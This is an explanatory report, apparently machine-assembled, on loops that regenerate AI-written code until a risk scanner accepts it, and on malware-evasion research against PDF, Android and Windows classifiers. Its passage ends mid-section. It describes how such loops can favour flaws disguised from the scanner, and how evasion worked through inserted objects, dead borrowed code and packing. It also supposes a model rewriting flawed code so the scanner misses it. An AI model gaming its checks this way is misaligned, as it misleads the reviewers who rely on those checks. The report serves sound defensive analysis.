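# Regenerating code until a risk classifier passes it: whether the loop selects safe code or disguised code

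## How a regenerate-until-pass loop works and what a pass shows

A regenerate-until-pass loop filters code as a machine writes it. A generator, usually a large language model, produces a piece of code, and a second program scores how dangerous the code looks. If the score is too high, the system rejects the code and generates another version, repeating until one passes. Several companies now ship these loops with their coding assistants because language models write a lot of code, and some of it contains security flaws.

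Before language models could write useful programs, malware researchers ran much the same loop with the opposite aim, repeatedly altering a malicious file until a classifier accepted it. Both loops stop when the classifier's score is low enough, regardless of what the code does when it runs. A pass could therefore mean that the loop found safe code, or that it found code whose danger the classifier cannot detect. How often each happens depends on a few quantities that are rather hard to measure.

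"Unsafe" code here means either programs written to do harm or ordinary programs with a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Researchers have also studied resampling as a safeguard for AI agents, which take actions as well as writing text.

### The loop and its parts

1. The generator produces a draft.
2. A risk scorer examines the draft and returns a number or a verdict.
3. The system compares the number with a threshold, the highest risk score it will accept.
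4. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system accepts the draft and stops.
5. If the score is above it, the system rejects the draft and returns to the first step, with or without telling the generator why.

Most real loops also cap the number of tries. The risk scorer can be, for example, a static analyser, which examines source code without running it, a classifier trained on known malware, or a second language model told to look for flaws. Some scorers return only "pass" or "fail", which amounts to a numeric score with the threshold already applied.

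### Loops in coding products

In October 2025, GitHub added a loop to its Copilot coding agent, which takes on a task, writes the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a person can review before it joins the project. The agent runs its new code through CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, compares newly added outside packages with a database of known vulnerabilities, and searches the code for secrets such as passwords and access keys (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality*, 2025). If a check finds a problem, Copilot tries to fix it before finishing the pull request. Project administrators can switch off individual checks, for instance where CodeQL takes too long (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026), so a pass can cover different checks in different projects.

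In June 2026 GitHub extended the checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Its announcement, *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026), credits the checks with preventing "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities". That figure includes only the problems the checks caught, so it can't show how many they missed.

A month later, GitHub released a version that starts from an existing alert, described in *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). The agent explores the relevant files, proposes a fix and reruns the original analysis to confirm that the alert closes. It iterates if needed, then opens a draft pull request for a person to review. A real repair closes the alert, but a rewrite that keeps the flaw in a form CodeQL does not match would also close it. The rerun gives the same result for both, so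 the human reviewer has to tell them apart.

Semgrep, which makes a static analyser of the same name, documents its Guardian plugin as a loop. When a coding agent writes or edits a file, the edit triggers a scan. If the scan produces findings, the agent receives them with a prompt to regenerate the code. The agent decides whether to do so, and any new code is scanned again. An earlier version of Semgrep's page described a stricter stopping rule, under which the agent regenerates until the scan comes back clean or the user dismisses the findings. When Semgrep (2025) announced its integration with the code editor Cursor, it also described an agent that regenerates code until it has fixed every finding.

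Snyk, another scanner company, suggests that users write the loop into their agent's standing instructions. The rules in its *Catch Vulnerabilities Early* tell the agent to scan new code, fix what the scan finds, scan again and repeat "until no issues are found". In *Secure at Inception*, Snyk wrote that models can repeat the process "until the code is secure". These are different stopping conditions, because whether code with no reported issues is secure depends on how often the scanner is wrong, and in which direction.

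Anthropic is more cautious in the documentation for its security guidance plugin, which checks the code that its model Claude writes. The plugin runs a simple pattern match on each file edit. At the end of each turn, a separate Claude call with a fresh context reviews the changes. If it finds problems, the plugin prompts the Claude instance that wrote the code to address them, at most three times in a row before control returns to the user. No layer of the plugin blocks the code, and Anthropic warns that the review model "can miss issues". GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents similarly warns that Copilot's code review may overlook problems, especially in large or complex changes, and may flag problems that do not exist.

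### Two kinds of error, and code in disguise

A wrong pass is unsafe or incorrect code that the scorer accepts. A false alarm is safe code that it rejects. Malware papers call a wrong pass a false negative, while papers on checking answers call it a false positive. A stricter threshold lets less unsafe code through but rejects more safe code.

A scorer's wrong passes tend to cluster, because it catches some kinds of unsafe code nearly always and others hardly ever. A single error rate hides this clustering, which matters a good deal in a loop. This report calls the first kind openly unsafe code and the second disguised code. "Disguised" implies no intent. A model with no information about the scanner can write a flaw that no scanner rule covers, and the effect on the loop is the same as if somebody had hidden it. The label also depends on the scorer, since code that is disguised to one may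 be openly unsafe to another.

Code can be disguised because its danger depends on what it does, while most scorers work from its form or from a limited sample of its behaviour. A functionality-preserving transformation, such as renaming a variable or splitting a long function into two, changes a program's form but not what it does. Programmers routinely make such changes for good reasons, but each can change the risk score without changing the risk. If a second draft scores lower than the first, the program may be safer or may only look different, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

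### Three ways to draw again

Loops differ in what they do with a rejection.

In blind regeneration, the system samples a new version from the same generator without giving it any feedback on what went wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) calls this resampling and distinguishes it from refinement, in which a model revises a single solution. The paper notes that practical systems combine the methods freely and that the boundary between them is not always clear.

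In regeneration with feedback, the generator receives the verdict, the score or the scanner's report before it tries again. All of the products above work this way. A model can use a description of the flaw to repair it, but the description also contains information about what the scorer reacts to.

Score-guided search keeps the versions that come closest to passing and varies them further. It works best when the classifier returns a numeric score, because a bare rejection gives no way to rank two failures. Of the three methods, it puts the most optimization pressure on the classifier, since each round favors whatever lowers the score. If the easiest way to lower the score is to change how the code is written rather than what it does, the search will tend to find that change.

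### What a pass shows

Blind regeneration is the simplest case to analyse, and the result is a useful baseline for the other two. Let u be the unsafe share of the generator's drafts, m the chance that an unsafe draft passes, and f the chance that the scorer rejects a safe one. Out of many drafts, a share u·m is unsafe and passes, and a share (1 − u)(1 − f) is safe and passes. There is no third way to pass. The unsafe share of what passes is therefore

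P(unsafe | pass) = u·m / (u·m + (1 − u)(1 − f))

This is Bayes' rule, which is sometimes easier to read as odds. Before scoring, the odds that a draft is unsafe are u to 1 − u. A pass multiplies those odds by m/(1 − f). *Odds Law* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for the odds that an answer is correct, and concludes that the multiplier depends only on the checker, not on how the generator produced the candidate. If m equals 1 − f, unsafe code passes as often as safe code and a pass carries no information. If m is zero, every draft that passes is safe. Stroebl and colleagues give the proof checker as an example of a checker that never passes a wrong answer, and they class unit tests and language-model judges as imperfect.

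A draft that passes on the fortieth try is as likely to be unsafe as one that passes on the first, because the formula does not contain the number of tries. The denominator above, s, is the chance that a single draft passes. For the loop to end at try k with unsafe code, the first k − 1 drafts must fail and the next must be both unsafe and accepted. The chance of that is (1 − s)^(k−1) · u·m. The chance that the loop ends at try k with any code, safe or unsafe, is (1 − s)^(k−1) · s. Dividing the first chance by the second cancels the factor containing k and leaves u·m/s.

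If each draft passes with probability s, the chance that at least one of N drafts passes is 1 − (1 − s)^N, which approaches one as N grows. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that when a system picks at random among accepted candidates, its chance of submitting a correct answer is the chance that anything passes times the share of accepted candidates that are correct. That share does not change with N, so success levels off at the checker's precision. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, find the same share of errors among accepted results for a system that retries until its checker accepts, which takes 1/s attempts on average.

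All of this assumes that the attempts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that a rejection changes nothing about the next attempt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* They conclude that, under it, retrying lowers the risk of ending with no accepted result, but only a different way of generating or checking makes the accepted results more reliable. The assumption also means that u is known and constant. When u is uncertain, a long run of rejections is itself evidence that the eventual pass is wrong, as Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mining or Synthesis?* for mathematical problems.

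Picking the best-scoring draft from a batch differs slightly from accepting the first draft under a threshold. Iyengar shows that as the batch grows, the result depends on the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates. For code, picking the lowest risk score filters out disguised drafts if they score as a little risky, but not if they score as well as the cleanest safe code.

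### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a generator writes 100 drafts, of which 80 are safe, 18 are openly unsafe and 2 are disguised.

| Kind of draft | Drafts | Chance of passing | Expected passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80 | 95% | 76.0 |
| Openly unsafe | 18 | 5% | 0.9 |
| Disguised | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| All | 100 | 78.7% | 78.7 |

In the formula, u is 20%, f is 5%, and m is 13.5%, because 2.7 of the 20 unsafe drafts pass. The loop reduces the unsafe share from 20% of drafts before scoring to 3.4% of accepted code (2.7 out of 78.7).

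The loop also changes the makeup of the remaining unsafe code. Disguised code made up 2 of the 20 unsafe drafts (10%), but it makes up 1.8 of the 2.7 unsafe passes (67%). The loop selects safe code overall, since 96.6% of what it accepts is safe, up from 80% of the drafts. Among the unsafe drafts, it selects disguised code. Disguised code's share of all code barely changes, from 2.0% of the drafts to 2.3% of the passes. Its share of the unsafe code rises because the scorer rejects most of the openly unsafe code.

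Which figure matters depends on the reader's goal. A developer who wants the next piece of code to be safe is much better off with the loop. A security reviewer has fewer flaws left to find, but most of them are the kind the scanner misses, so its clean report does not help locate them.

Catching more of the openly unsafe drafts has limited benefit. If the scorer caught all of them, the unsafe share of accepted code would fall from 3.4% to 2.3%, and all the remaining unsafe code would be disguised. Running the same scorer again would not help much either. Zhao and colleagues show that when several checks must agree, each added check reduces the odds of an error by a further factor, provided that the checks err independently and accept correct work more often than wrong work. Checks on disguised code do not err independently. A deterministic analyser returns the same verdict on the same file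 every time, and different judges often miss the same errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

Small error rates also add up over a project. If 3.4% of accepted pieces are unsafe and errors are independent, a project built from twenty accepted pieces has about an even chance of containing at least one unsafe piece. Zhao and colleagues use the same arithmetic to calculate the chance that a chain of accepted steps contains an error.

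Giving the generator the scanner's report can make the code that passes either safer or less safe. Suppose that, in this example, the generator uses the report to repair half of its openly unsafe drafts. A hundred new drafts then contain 89 safe, 9 openly unsafe and 2 disguised, and 2.6% of those that pass are unsafe, compared with 3.4% under blind regeneration. If the generator instead rewrites the same half into a form the scanner misses, the hundred contain 80 safe, 9 openly unsafe and 11 disguised, and 12% of those that pass are unsafe. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the pass rate alone, which rises to 86.8% in the first and 86.4% in the second. Real feedback presumably leads to some of both, in a proportion that would have to be measured.

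### A generator that writes only unsafe code

A second hypothetical generator, judged by the same scorer, writes no safe code. Of its 100 drafts, 90 are openly unsafe and 10 are disguised. It could be a model instructed to produce malware, or one given a task that no safe program can fulfil. On average, the scorer passes 4.5 of the openly unsafe drafts and 9 of the disguised ones, so 13.5% of drafts pass.

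That is the same m as before, since one unsafe draft in ten is disguised in both cases, so the scorer performs equally well on both generators. But u is now 100%, so the formula gives P(unsafe | pass) = 1 for any m above zero, which means every draft that passes is unsafe.

| Tries allowed | Something passes, first generator | Something passes, second generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 13.5% |
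| 5 | more than 99.9% | 52% |
| 20 | more than 99.9% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |
| Unsafe share of passes, at any number of tries | 3.4% | 100% |

With a single try, this scorer is a respectable defence against the second generator. It stops 86.5% of the unsafe code, and those requests return no code. With five tries, the loop delivers unsafe code more than half the time, and with no cap it always does, after 7.4 tries on average. The scorer is equally accurate on every try, but the loop keeps regenerating code until the scorer makes an error or the tries run out.

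Blocking once and regenerating therefore give different results, even with the same scorer and threshold. For the first generator, regenerating is mostly beneficial. A single try leaves 21% of requests unanswered, and some of those rejections are false alarms on good code. Trying again turns a false alarm into a short delay, which is why Stroebl and colleagues treat that kind of error as less serious. Regenerating also slightly raises the chance that a request ends in unsafe code, from 2.7% with one try to 3.4% with unlimited tries, because fewer requests end with nothing. For the second generator, all of the protection came from the rejections, so regenerating removes it.

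A pass looks the same in both cases. Interpreting it requires an estimate of u for the specific generator and task, and the scorer's result on the accepted draft does not provide one.

Some products block rejected code instead of regenerating it. Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* describes how the Claude Security plugin does this. One agent drafts a patch for a known flaw, and an independent agent reviews it. The user receives the patch only if the reviewer can vouch that it addresses the flaw, introduces no new vulnerability and leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged. Otherwise, the user receives a short note explaining why there is no patch. A rejection ends the attempt, but a user who keeps asking until a patch arrives is running a regenerate-until-pass loop manually.

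## PDF malware changed at random until a classifier accepts it

Malware researchers have built loops that resemble the hypothetical generator with no safe drafts. In 2016 and 2017, two teams took the same 500 malicious PDF files and changed each one at random until a classifier accepted it. Both teams got every file past two classifiers that had scored above 99.7% in ordinary accuracy tests, and the malware still worked.

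The second team also found that unguided random changes nearly always broke the malware before the classifier accepted the file. Working malware got through because both teams ran the changed files in a test environment and made further changes only to those that still did harm.

### Two classifiers that look at structure

A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts, images and sometimes scripts. PDF malware hides an exploit in one of these objects, and the exploit runs when a vulnerable PDF reader opens the file. Malware authors found many ways to hide their scripts, so classifier designers began to examine the structure of the whole file instead. They assumed that malicious PDFs are structured differently from harmless ones.

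PDFrate measures properties such as the number of fonts, the size and position of objects, and the recorded author and creation date. Its score is the share of its 1,000 decision trees that classify the file as malicious, and the usual threshold is 0.5. Both teams used an open-source copy that performs almost identically to the original.

Hidost records which of 6,087 structural features a file has. A support vector machine then separates malicious files from harmless ones with a boundary, and a file's score is its distance from that boundary, positive for malicious and negative for harmless. Hidost's designers wanted it to resist evasion and had some evidence that it did. Under what they called the "strongest conceivable mimicry attack", the number of malicious files it wrongly passed, out of 5,000, rose only from 28 to 30.

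### Random changes, a score and a sandbox

The first team, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), used score-guided search in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*. Their program made variants of a malicious file by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing objects, taking new ones from harmless PDFs. It then made further changes to the lowest-scoring variants. The program had no information about how either classifier worked, but the researchers chose to have it change the file's structure, which both classifiers examine.

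Random changes to a file can easily stop its exploit from working, so the program also ran each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine with an old version of Adobe's PDF reader and a simulated internet connection. A variant counted as still harmful if it tried to contact the same addresses as the original file. Otherwise, the program replaced it with the original or with an earlier variant that still worked. This check was easier than recognising malware in general because it only had to confirm one known behaviour in one known file.

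Xu and colleagues also tried a simpler check, which looked for the malicious payload without confirming that it ran. This produced many apparent successes that would not have worked as malware. An evasion rate therefore depends on how the researchers tested for harm, and researchers who skip the test can count broken files as dangerous.

The 500 files came from an archive of 10,980. The researchers excluded most of the archive because the sandbox could not reproduce the files' network activity, which left 1,384 candidates. PDFrate detected 1,378 of these, Hidost detected 502, and the researchers kept the 500 that both detected.

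Hidost had therefore missed 882 of the 1,384 candidates, or 64%, before any search began. In its designers' test, on a different collection of malware, it had missed 0.56%. One possible reason for the difference is that all the candidates had passed through software that took each file apart and wrote it out again, which may have changed the structure Hidost relies on.

| | PDFrate | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
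| Accuracy on ordinary test files | 99.76% | 99.96% |
| Wrong passes among ordinary malicious test files | 0.00% | 0.56% |
| Evasion rate under search (500 files) | 100% | 100% |
| Accepted, still harmful variants found | 16,985 | 2,859 |
| Time for all 500 files on one desktop computer | about 6 days | about 2 days |

Xu and colleagues' conference slides show accuracy figures beside the evasion rates, but the accuracy was measured on files that nobody had selected by score. Once a search chooses variants by score, the test files no longer represent the files the classifier receives. The search took an average of 16 minutes per file to defeat PDFrate and 5 minutes to defeat Hidost, which was built to resist evasion. Most of that time was spent in the sandbox, checking that the malware still worked.

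A single change was enough to get 162 of the 500 files past PDFrate, while the hardest 100 needed long series of changes. Files that PDFrate had originally scored as almost certainly malicious tended to be harder. The program also saved changes that had worked on one file and tried them on the next, which made later searches considerably faster.

### What the classifiers had learned

Both classifiers relied on features that correlated with malware in the training data but had little to do with causing harm. Fonts are the clearest example. An exploit doesn't need text, and Xu and colleagues write that the malware writers had been "too lazy to insert any text". Most of the malicious training files therefore had no fonts, while nearly every harmless PDF has some. PDFrate learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious, a rule that stops working when someone adds a font to a malicious file.

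In one example, material from harmless documents lowered a file's PDFrate score from 0.998 to 0.43, below the threshold, and left the exploit unchanged. Of the features that changed, the font count contributed most to the drop.

Hidost had a similar weakness with metadata, the descriptive information that ordinary PDF software adds automatically. Hand-made malware often lacks metadata, so adding some made a malicious file look more ordinary. PDFrate's count of embedded scripts sounds closely tied to harm, but PDFrate only counted a keyword, and the reader program would run a script without that keyword.

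These features had worked well on the test files because the test malware shared traits with the training malware. Xu and colleagues doubted that more training data of the same kind would help, since no collection can include malware that people have yet to write in response to the classifier. They thought a robust classifier would need features that are hard to change without disrupting the harmful behaviour. Such a classifier is difficult to build, and a later section covers attempts to do so.

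The researchers also tested whether files that had passed one classifier would pass the other, which served as a held-out scorer because its results had not guided the search. Variants tuned to pass PDFrate also passed Hidost for only 2 of the 500 original files, while variants tuned to pass Hidost also passed PDFrate for 388 of the 500.

So a held-out scorer can protect nearly perfectly or rather poorly, depending on which features the two scorers share. Changes that evaded PDFrate mostly left Hidost's structural features alone, but changes to those features also shifted the counts and positions that PDFrate measures. Xu and colleagues also report in their slides that 179 of 380 files (47.1%) evaded Gmail's classifier.

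### A race between losing harm and gaining acceptance

Xu and colleagues suggested hiding the classifier's scores as a defense, and thought this might make their method infeasible because its search depends on them. Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) tested this defense on the same 500 files in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*. They retrained both classifiers without those files and made the classifiers return only "accept" or "reject".

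To tell which rejected files were closer to passing, Dang and colleagues counted changes. They took a malicious file, applied one random change after another, and noted two points along the way:

- The malice-flipping distance, m, is the number of changes until the file stops being harmful.
- The reject-flipping distance, r, is the number of changes until the classifier accepts it.

The difference r − m is called the gap. A passing file is harmful only if the gap is negative, meaning the classifier accepts the file before it stops being harmful. Suppose a file stops being harmful at the fourth change and the classifier accepts it at the sixth. The gap is 2, and the first version to pass is harmless. If the classifier instead accepts it at the third change and it stops being harmful at the fifth, the gap is −2, and the first version to pass is working malware.

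This treats what happens at each distance as permanent. Dang and colleagues assume that random changes will almost never repair a broken exploit, because that takes careful construction, and that a file the classifier has accepted will stay accepted after further changes. The second assumption is less obvious, but if it failed, it would spoil the measurement for only one series of changes.

In tests against Hidost, one example file became harmless after an average of 42 changes, well before the average of 60 it took for Hidost to accept it.

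The researchers then made 200 variants of the file, measured both distances for each, and found a correlation of 0.34 between the two distances. Some positive correlation is expected, because a classifier that responds to harm should tend to reject a file for longer when its harm lasts longer. If the classifier tracked harm perfectly, the two distances would always be equal and no harmful file could pass. Here, one distance accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other (0.34 squared), so a file could easily be accepted before it stops being harmful. This figure comes from variants of a single file, so it may not be typical.

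Dang and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of how random changes affect a malicious file. Each file has two hidden numbers, a and b, which both start at 1. Every change subtracts a random amount from each. The file is harmful as long as a is above zero, and the classifier rejects it as long as b is above zero. Based on their measurements, the researchers set the average subtraction at 0.024 for a and 0.017 for b. At those rates, the file stops being harmful after about 42 changes (1/0.024), and the classifier stops rejecting it after about 59 (1/0.017). Working malware gets through only if b happens to reach zero before a does.

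In simulations of this model, an unguided search needed roughly 1,000 to 1,600 series of changes, which Dang and colleagues call paths, to find one success. The results with real files were similar, with an average of 1,048 random paths per success against PDFrate and about 1,550 against Hidost.

### What an unguided loop would have accepted

Those averages allow an estimate that the researchers did not make. If a loop changed a malicious PDF at random, stopped as soon as the classifier accepted it, and never ran the file in a sandbox, it would produce working malware on the order of once in a thousand runs. In nearly all the other runs, the classifier would accept a file whose exploit had already broken.

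In this loop, then, passing the classifier would be a fairly reliable sign that a file was safe, even though every file started out malicious and the classifier relied on superficial features. The sign would be reliable mainly because the changes were so destructive, with little contribution from the classifier.

The estimate is rough. The files differed in difficulty, so some would get through far more often than one time in a thousand. The sandbox checked only for particular network activity, and a file could in principle be harmful in some other way. It also made mistakes. When Xu and colleagues ran each original file ten times, this activity appeared in 95% of runs on average, but in only half the runs for the least consistent files, so some variants that counted as broken may have been working. These problems seem unlikely to change the conclusion that random changes usually destroyed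 the harmful behaviour before the classifier accepted the file.

Both loops use the same classifier and the same random changes, but only the one with the sandbox reliably produces disguised code. Without the sandbox, almost all of the files that pass would be broken. The sandbox is a separate test that rejects those files, leaving the rare variants that are both harmful and accepted by the classifier.

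Guiding the search made those rare variants much easier to find. After each round of random paths, Dang and colleagues continued from the paths with the smallest gaps, where the classifier had accepted the file soonest after it stopped being harmful. Most files then needed only 60 to 120 paths to evade PDFrate, and 95% needed at most 220 to evade Hidost.

Guided search reduced classifier queries less than it reduced sandbox runs, because it has to query the classifier more than once per path to find where acceptance begins. An efficient unguided search queries it only once per path, on the last version that is still harmful. Guided search still used two to four times fewer queries than that against PDFrate, and mostly two to three times fewer against Hidost. Sandbox runs are slow, and the average time to get a file past Hidost fell from 40 minutes to 5.

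### Hidden scores, strict thresholds and query caps

Guided search got all 500 files past both classifiers using only accept-or-reject verdicts, so hiding the score did not stop it. Dang and colleagues then made the task harder by setting stricter thresholds, so that a file had to look more harmless to pass, and by giving up on any file after 2,500 queries to the classifier. They also ran the score-guided method from the 2016 experiment under the same limits.

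| Classifier and threshold | Unguided search | Guided by accept/reject | Guided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate, 0.40 | 38% | 67% | 52% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 5% | 35% | 26% |
| Hidost, −0.25 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidost, −0.50 | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| Hidost, −0.75 | 8% | 62% | 50% |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that the search that could see the classifier's scores did worse than Dang and colleagues' search, which could not. They suspect two reasons. Their method uses the sandbox's verdicts to judge how close a file is to success, while the older method uses them only to discard broken files. The number of changes until acceptance may also be a better guide to progress than the classifier's score.

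The comparison is a little unfair to the older method, because the researchers switched off its ability to reuse changes that had worked on other files. The results support the narrower conclusion that a search can do well without scores, but they don't show that scores are useless to a search. Xu and colleagues, who had suggested hiding the scores, accepted the narrower conclusion. Later that year, Evans, Xu and Qi cited the new result in a talk, *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (2017), under the heading "Binary Classifier Output is Enough".

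Stricter thresholds had a large effect, especially on unguided search. The formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − s)^N, can be used to estimate this effect, with s now the chance that one random path succeeds. If all files were equally hard, the 5% evasion rate after 2,500 queries at a threshold of 0.35 would mean that about one path in 49,000 succeeds. At PDFrate's normal threshold of 0.5, about one in 1,048 did, so success was almost fifty times rarer at the stricter threshold.

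The low percentages also depend on the cap on queries. Under the same assumption, a search with ten times as many queries would get about 40% of the files past the strict version of PDFrate, up from 5%. Evans and colleagues reported that their own search still found working variants with PDFrate's threshold at 0.25. With a strict threshold, each success takes more queries, and the search fails if it reaches the cap first.

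A stricter threshold can also cause more false alarms. PDFrate's designers reported that moving the threshold anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly affected accuracy, because most ordinary files score close to 0 or 1. If that holds in practice, PDFrate could be made considerably stricter without many more false alarms. Dang and colleagues did not measure false alarms at the strict settings, and recommended studying the idea further.

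Query caps are realistic in the setting they had in mind, where an attacker emails files to their own account to see which ones the server blocks. The server can cut off a sender after a limited number of attempts. It could also store earlier submissions and compare new ones with them, since the variants in a search tend to resemble one another. Neither measure helps if the attacker can run a copy of the classifier privately, as both teams did.

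### From PDF files to regenerated code

An ordinary coding loop doesn't start from a known harmful behaviour, and it has no counterpart to the sandbox to discard drafts that lose that behaviour. If a coding assistant's revisions were as random as the changes to these PDFs, they would probably remove most flaws, and much of the program, before the scanner accepted the code. The 100% evasion rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a coding loop ends in disguised code.

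The figure of one in a thousand also doesn't apply to language models, because they don't revise code by inserting and deleting pieces at random. They usually make changes meant to keep the program working, so they are much better than random change at preserving whatever the program does, including anything harmful. A generator that preserves behaviour lengthens the malice-flipping distance, which makes the classifier more likely to accept the code before the harmful behaviour is lost.

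The generator can thus take over the sandbox's role without anyone intending it. A model told to write malware will try to keep the malicious function through every revision. Given an ordinary task, the model tries to keep the requested feature, and many projects also run tests that reject versions where it no longer works. If the danger is part of how the feature works, those tests preserve both the feature and the danger. If the flaw is incidental, such as a missing check on user input, the tests will usually pass with or without it, so only the model's own tendencies could preserve it.

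Feedback can shorten the malice-flipping distance, perhaps to a single revision, by prompting a real repair, or it can shorten the reject-flipping distance by prompting a rewrite that only hides the flaw. Telling which happened would require testing the accepted code for the original flaw, as the sandbox did for PDFs. Studies of Windows and Android malware state this requirement explicitly for programs that must keep working after they change.

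The race applies only to loops that revise an existing draft. Blind regeneration starts from scratch each time, so harm can't gradually disappear through successive edits.

The result on hidden scores is more directly relevant to coding products, because their generators typically receive the scanner's findings, which contain far more information than "accept" or "reject". Withholding the findings would make it harder to learn what the scanner reacts to, but the PDF experiments suggest that a persistent search could still succeed. It would also deprive the model of information it needs to make a real repair.

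Verdicts alone can't always guide a search. Dang and colleagues describe a case in which every change either removes the harm entirely or leaves it intact, and either wins acceptance or brings it no closer. No rejected version that is still harmful is then nearer to success than another, so guided search does no better than unguided search. Some flaws in source code are arguably all-or-nothing in this way, since a program either checks an input or doesn't. Scanner rules can be too, when a rule either matches a line or doesn't. Against such a scanner, a search that makes small random changes would get little guidance, while a language model could still reach an accepted version in one large rewrite.

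## Windows and Android malware that must keep working after it is changed

The PDF searches broke nearly every file they changed and relied on a sandbox to find the few that still worked. Researchers who study Windows programs and Android apps use the same loop, but they usually try to avoid this breakage by allowing only changes that should preserve a program's behaviour.

If the changes preserve behaviour, every file that passes the classifier is still working malware. If they sometimes break the program, some of the files that pass are harmless because they no longer work. Studies differ a great deal in how carefully they check whether the changed files still work.

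### Changing the numbers and changing the program

Most of these classifiers convert a program into a list of numbers, called features, and score the list. DREBIN, an Android malware classifier, checks an app for a large set of items, such as permissions and web addresses, and adds up the weights of those it finds. In theory, an attacker can lower the score just by adding enough items that DREBIN associates with harmless apps.

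But to infect a phone, the attacker needs a real app that produces that list of numbers, and there may be none. This is hardly a problem for images, because an attacker can adjust each pixel separately. It is harder for programs because many programs can share the same list, many lists match no working program, and no formula converts a list back into an app.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the two settings the feature space and the problem space. In the problem space, a disguise has to meet four requirements:

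- It can use only the transformations available to the attacker, which might include adding code but not removing it.
- The program's relevant behaviour has to survive. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the researchers define this as passing the same set of tests.
- The result has to look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The disguise has to survive preprocessing, meaning automatic clean-up such as deleting code that can never run.

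Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the PDF disguises would fail if a defender's preprocessing removed superficial features, such as the presence of fonts, before scoring.

Meeting all these requirements brings in changes that the attacker never wanted. To make an app appear to use a certain system service, the attacker has to add a call to that service, with valid parameters and whatever supporting code the call needs, and the classifier measures those additions too. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features. If x is the original list, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the classifier ends up scoring

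x + δ + η

The side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker generally can't calculate them in advance. The same added code can even have different side effects in two different programs. This helps explain why these attacks run as a loop, since the attacker has to make a change and then check the score.

The paper proves a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a working disguise to exist. The necessary condition is that some permitted change to the numbers alone is enough to make the classifier accept the list. This must hold because a disguised program that passes has its own list, which obeys every limit that real programs obey. The sufficient condition is that an acceptable list exists and the attacker has transformations that can produce any permitted change to the numbers exactly. Images come close to meeting the sufficient condition, while programs generally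 don't.

The necessary condition is useful to a defender because proving that no permitted list passes would rule out every disguise made with the same transformations. A failed search for a disguise would not prove that none exists. For example, if extra features can only raise a classifier's score, adding features would never help malware pass. However, Pierazzi and colleagues note that an early Windows classifier of this kind detected less malware and raised many false alarms.

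### Borrowed code that never runs

Pierazzi and colleagues then attacked DREBIN by copying pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Each piece sits behind a condition that is never true, so it never runs, but DREBIN analyzes apps without running them and still counts its features. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads the weight over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. They assumed an attacker with full knowledge of both classifiers, which is more than most real attackers would have.

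The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, including 5,952 malicious apps for testing. The reported evasion rate was 100% against both classifiers, but it excludes apps that the code-copying tool failed to rebuild.

| | DREBIN | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious test apps detected before any change | 5,330 | 4,108 |
| Rebuilt and accepted, aiming just past the threshold | 89.5% | 80.4% |
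| Rebuilt and accepted, aiming well inside the harmless range | 85.0% | 73.3% |

The researchers attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype and see no theoretical obstacle. This explanation seems fair, but someone using this tool would still have gotten the rates in the table.

Sec-SVM missed 31% of the malicious apps before anyone disguised them, compared with 10% for DREBIN, so the lower rows overstate its advantage. If those misses are added to the disguised apps in the middle row, about 86% of the test malware would get past Sec-SVM and 91% past DREBIN. The hardening therefore helped little overall, although part of the drop in Sec-SVM's detection rate came from the way the researchers had to train it.

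Sec-SVM forced the attack to add more features, but the resulting apps were not much more unusual than those that fooled DREBIN, as measured by general statistics, and most stayed within the normal range for harmless apps. One piece of borrowed code can carry many features, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

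### Why the score moves when behaviour doesn't

The most common way to change malware without breaking it is to add content, such as borrowed code. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes several tools that modify Windows malware, all of which can add something, such as padding, an extra section or an unused entry in the list of outside functions the program may call. EMBER, a classifier that much of this research targets, measures the file's size, its mix of byte values, its text strings and its imported functions. Additions change those measurements, while the harmful part stays where it was and keeps working.

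A second family of changes rearranges the file's structure. A tool might rename the file's sections, or pack the program so that it unpacks itself when it starts. The file then looks different to a classifier that relies on layout, although the computer eventually carries out the same steps. This can raise or lower the score. According to Košťál and Jureček, packing was the most reliable change for Gym-malware, an early tool. But *PhantomCall* (2026), a study of three Windows classifiers, tested two standard packing and protection tools on two of them and found that at most 3.8% of samples got past either one. For one of the two classifiers, packing destroyed the structure that the classifier expected and made the file look more suspicious.

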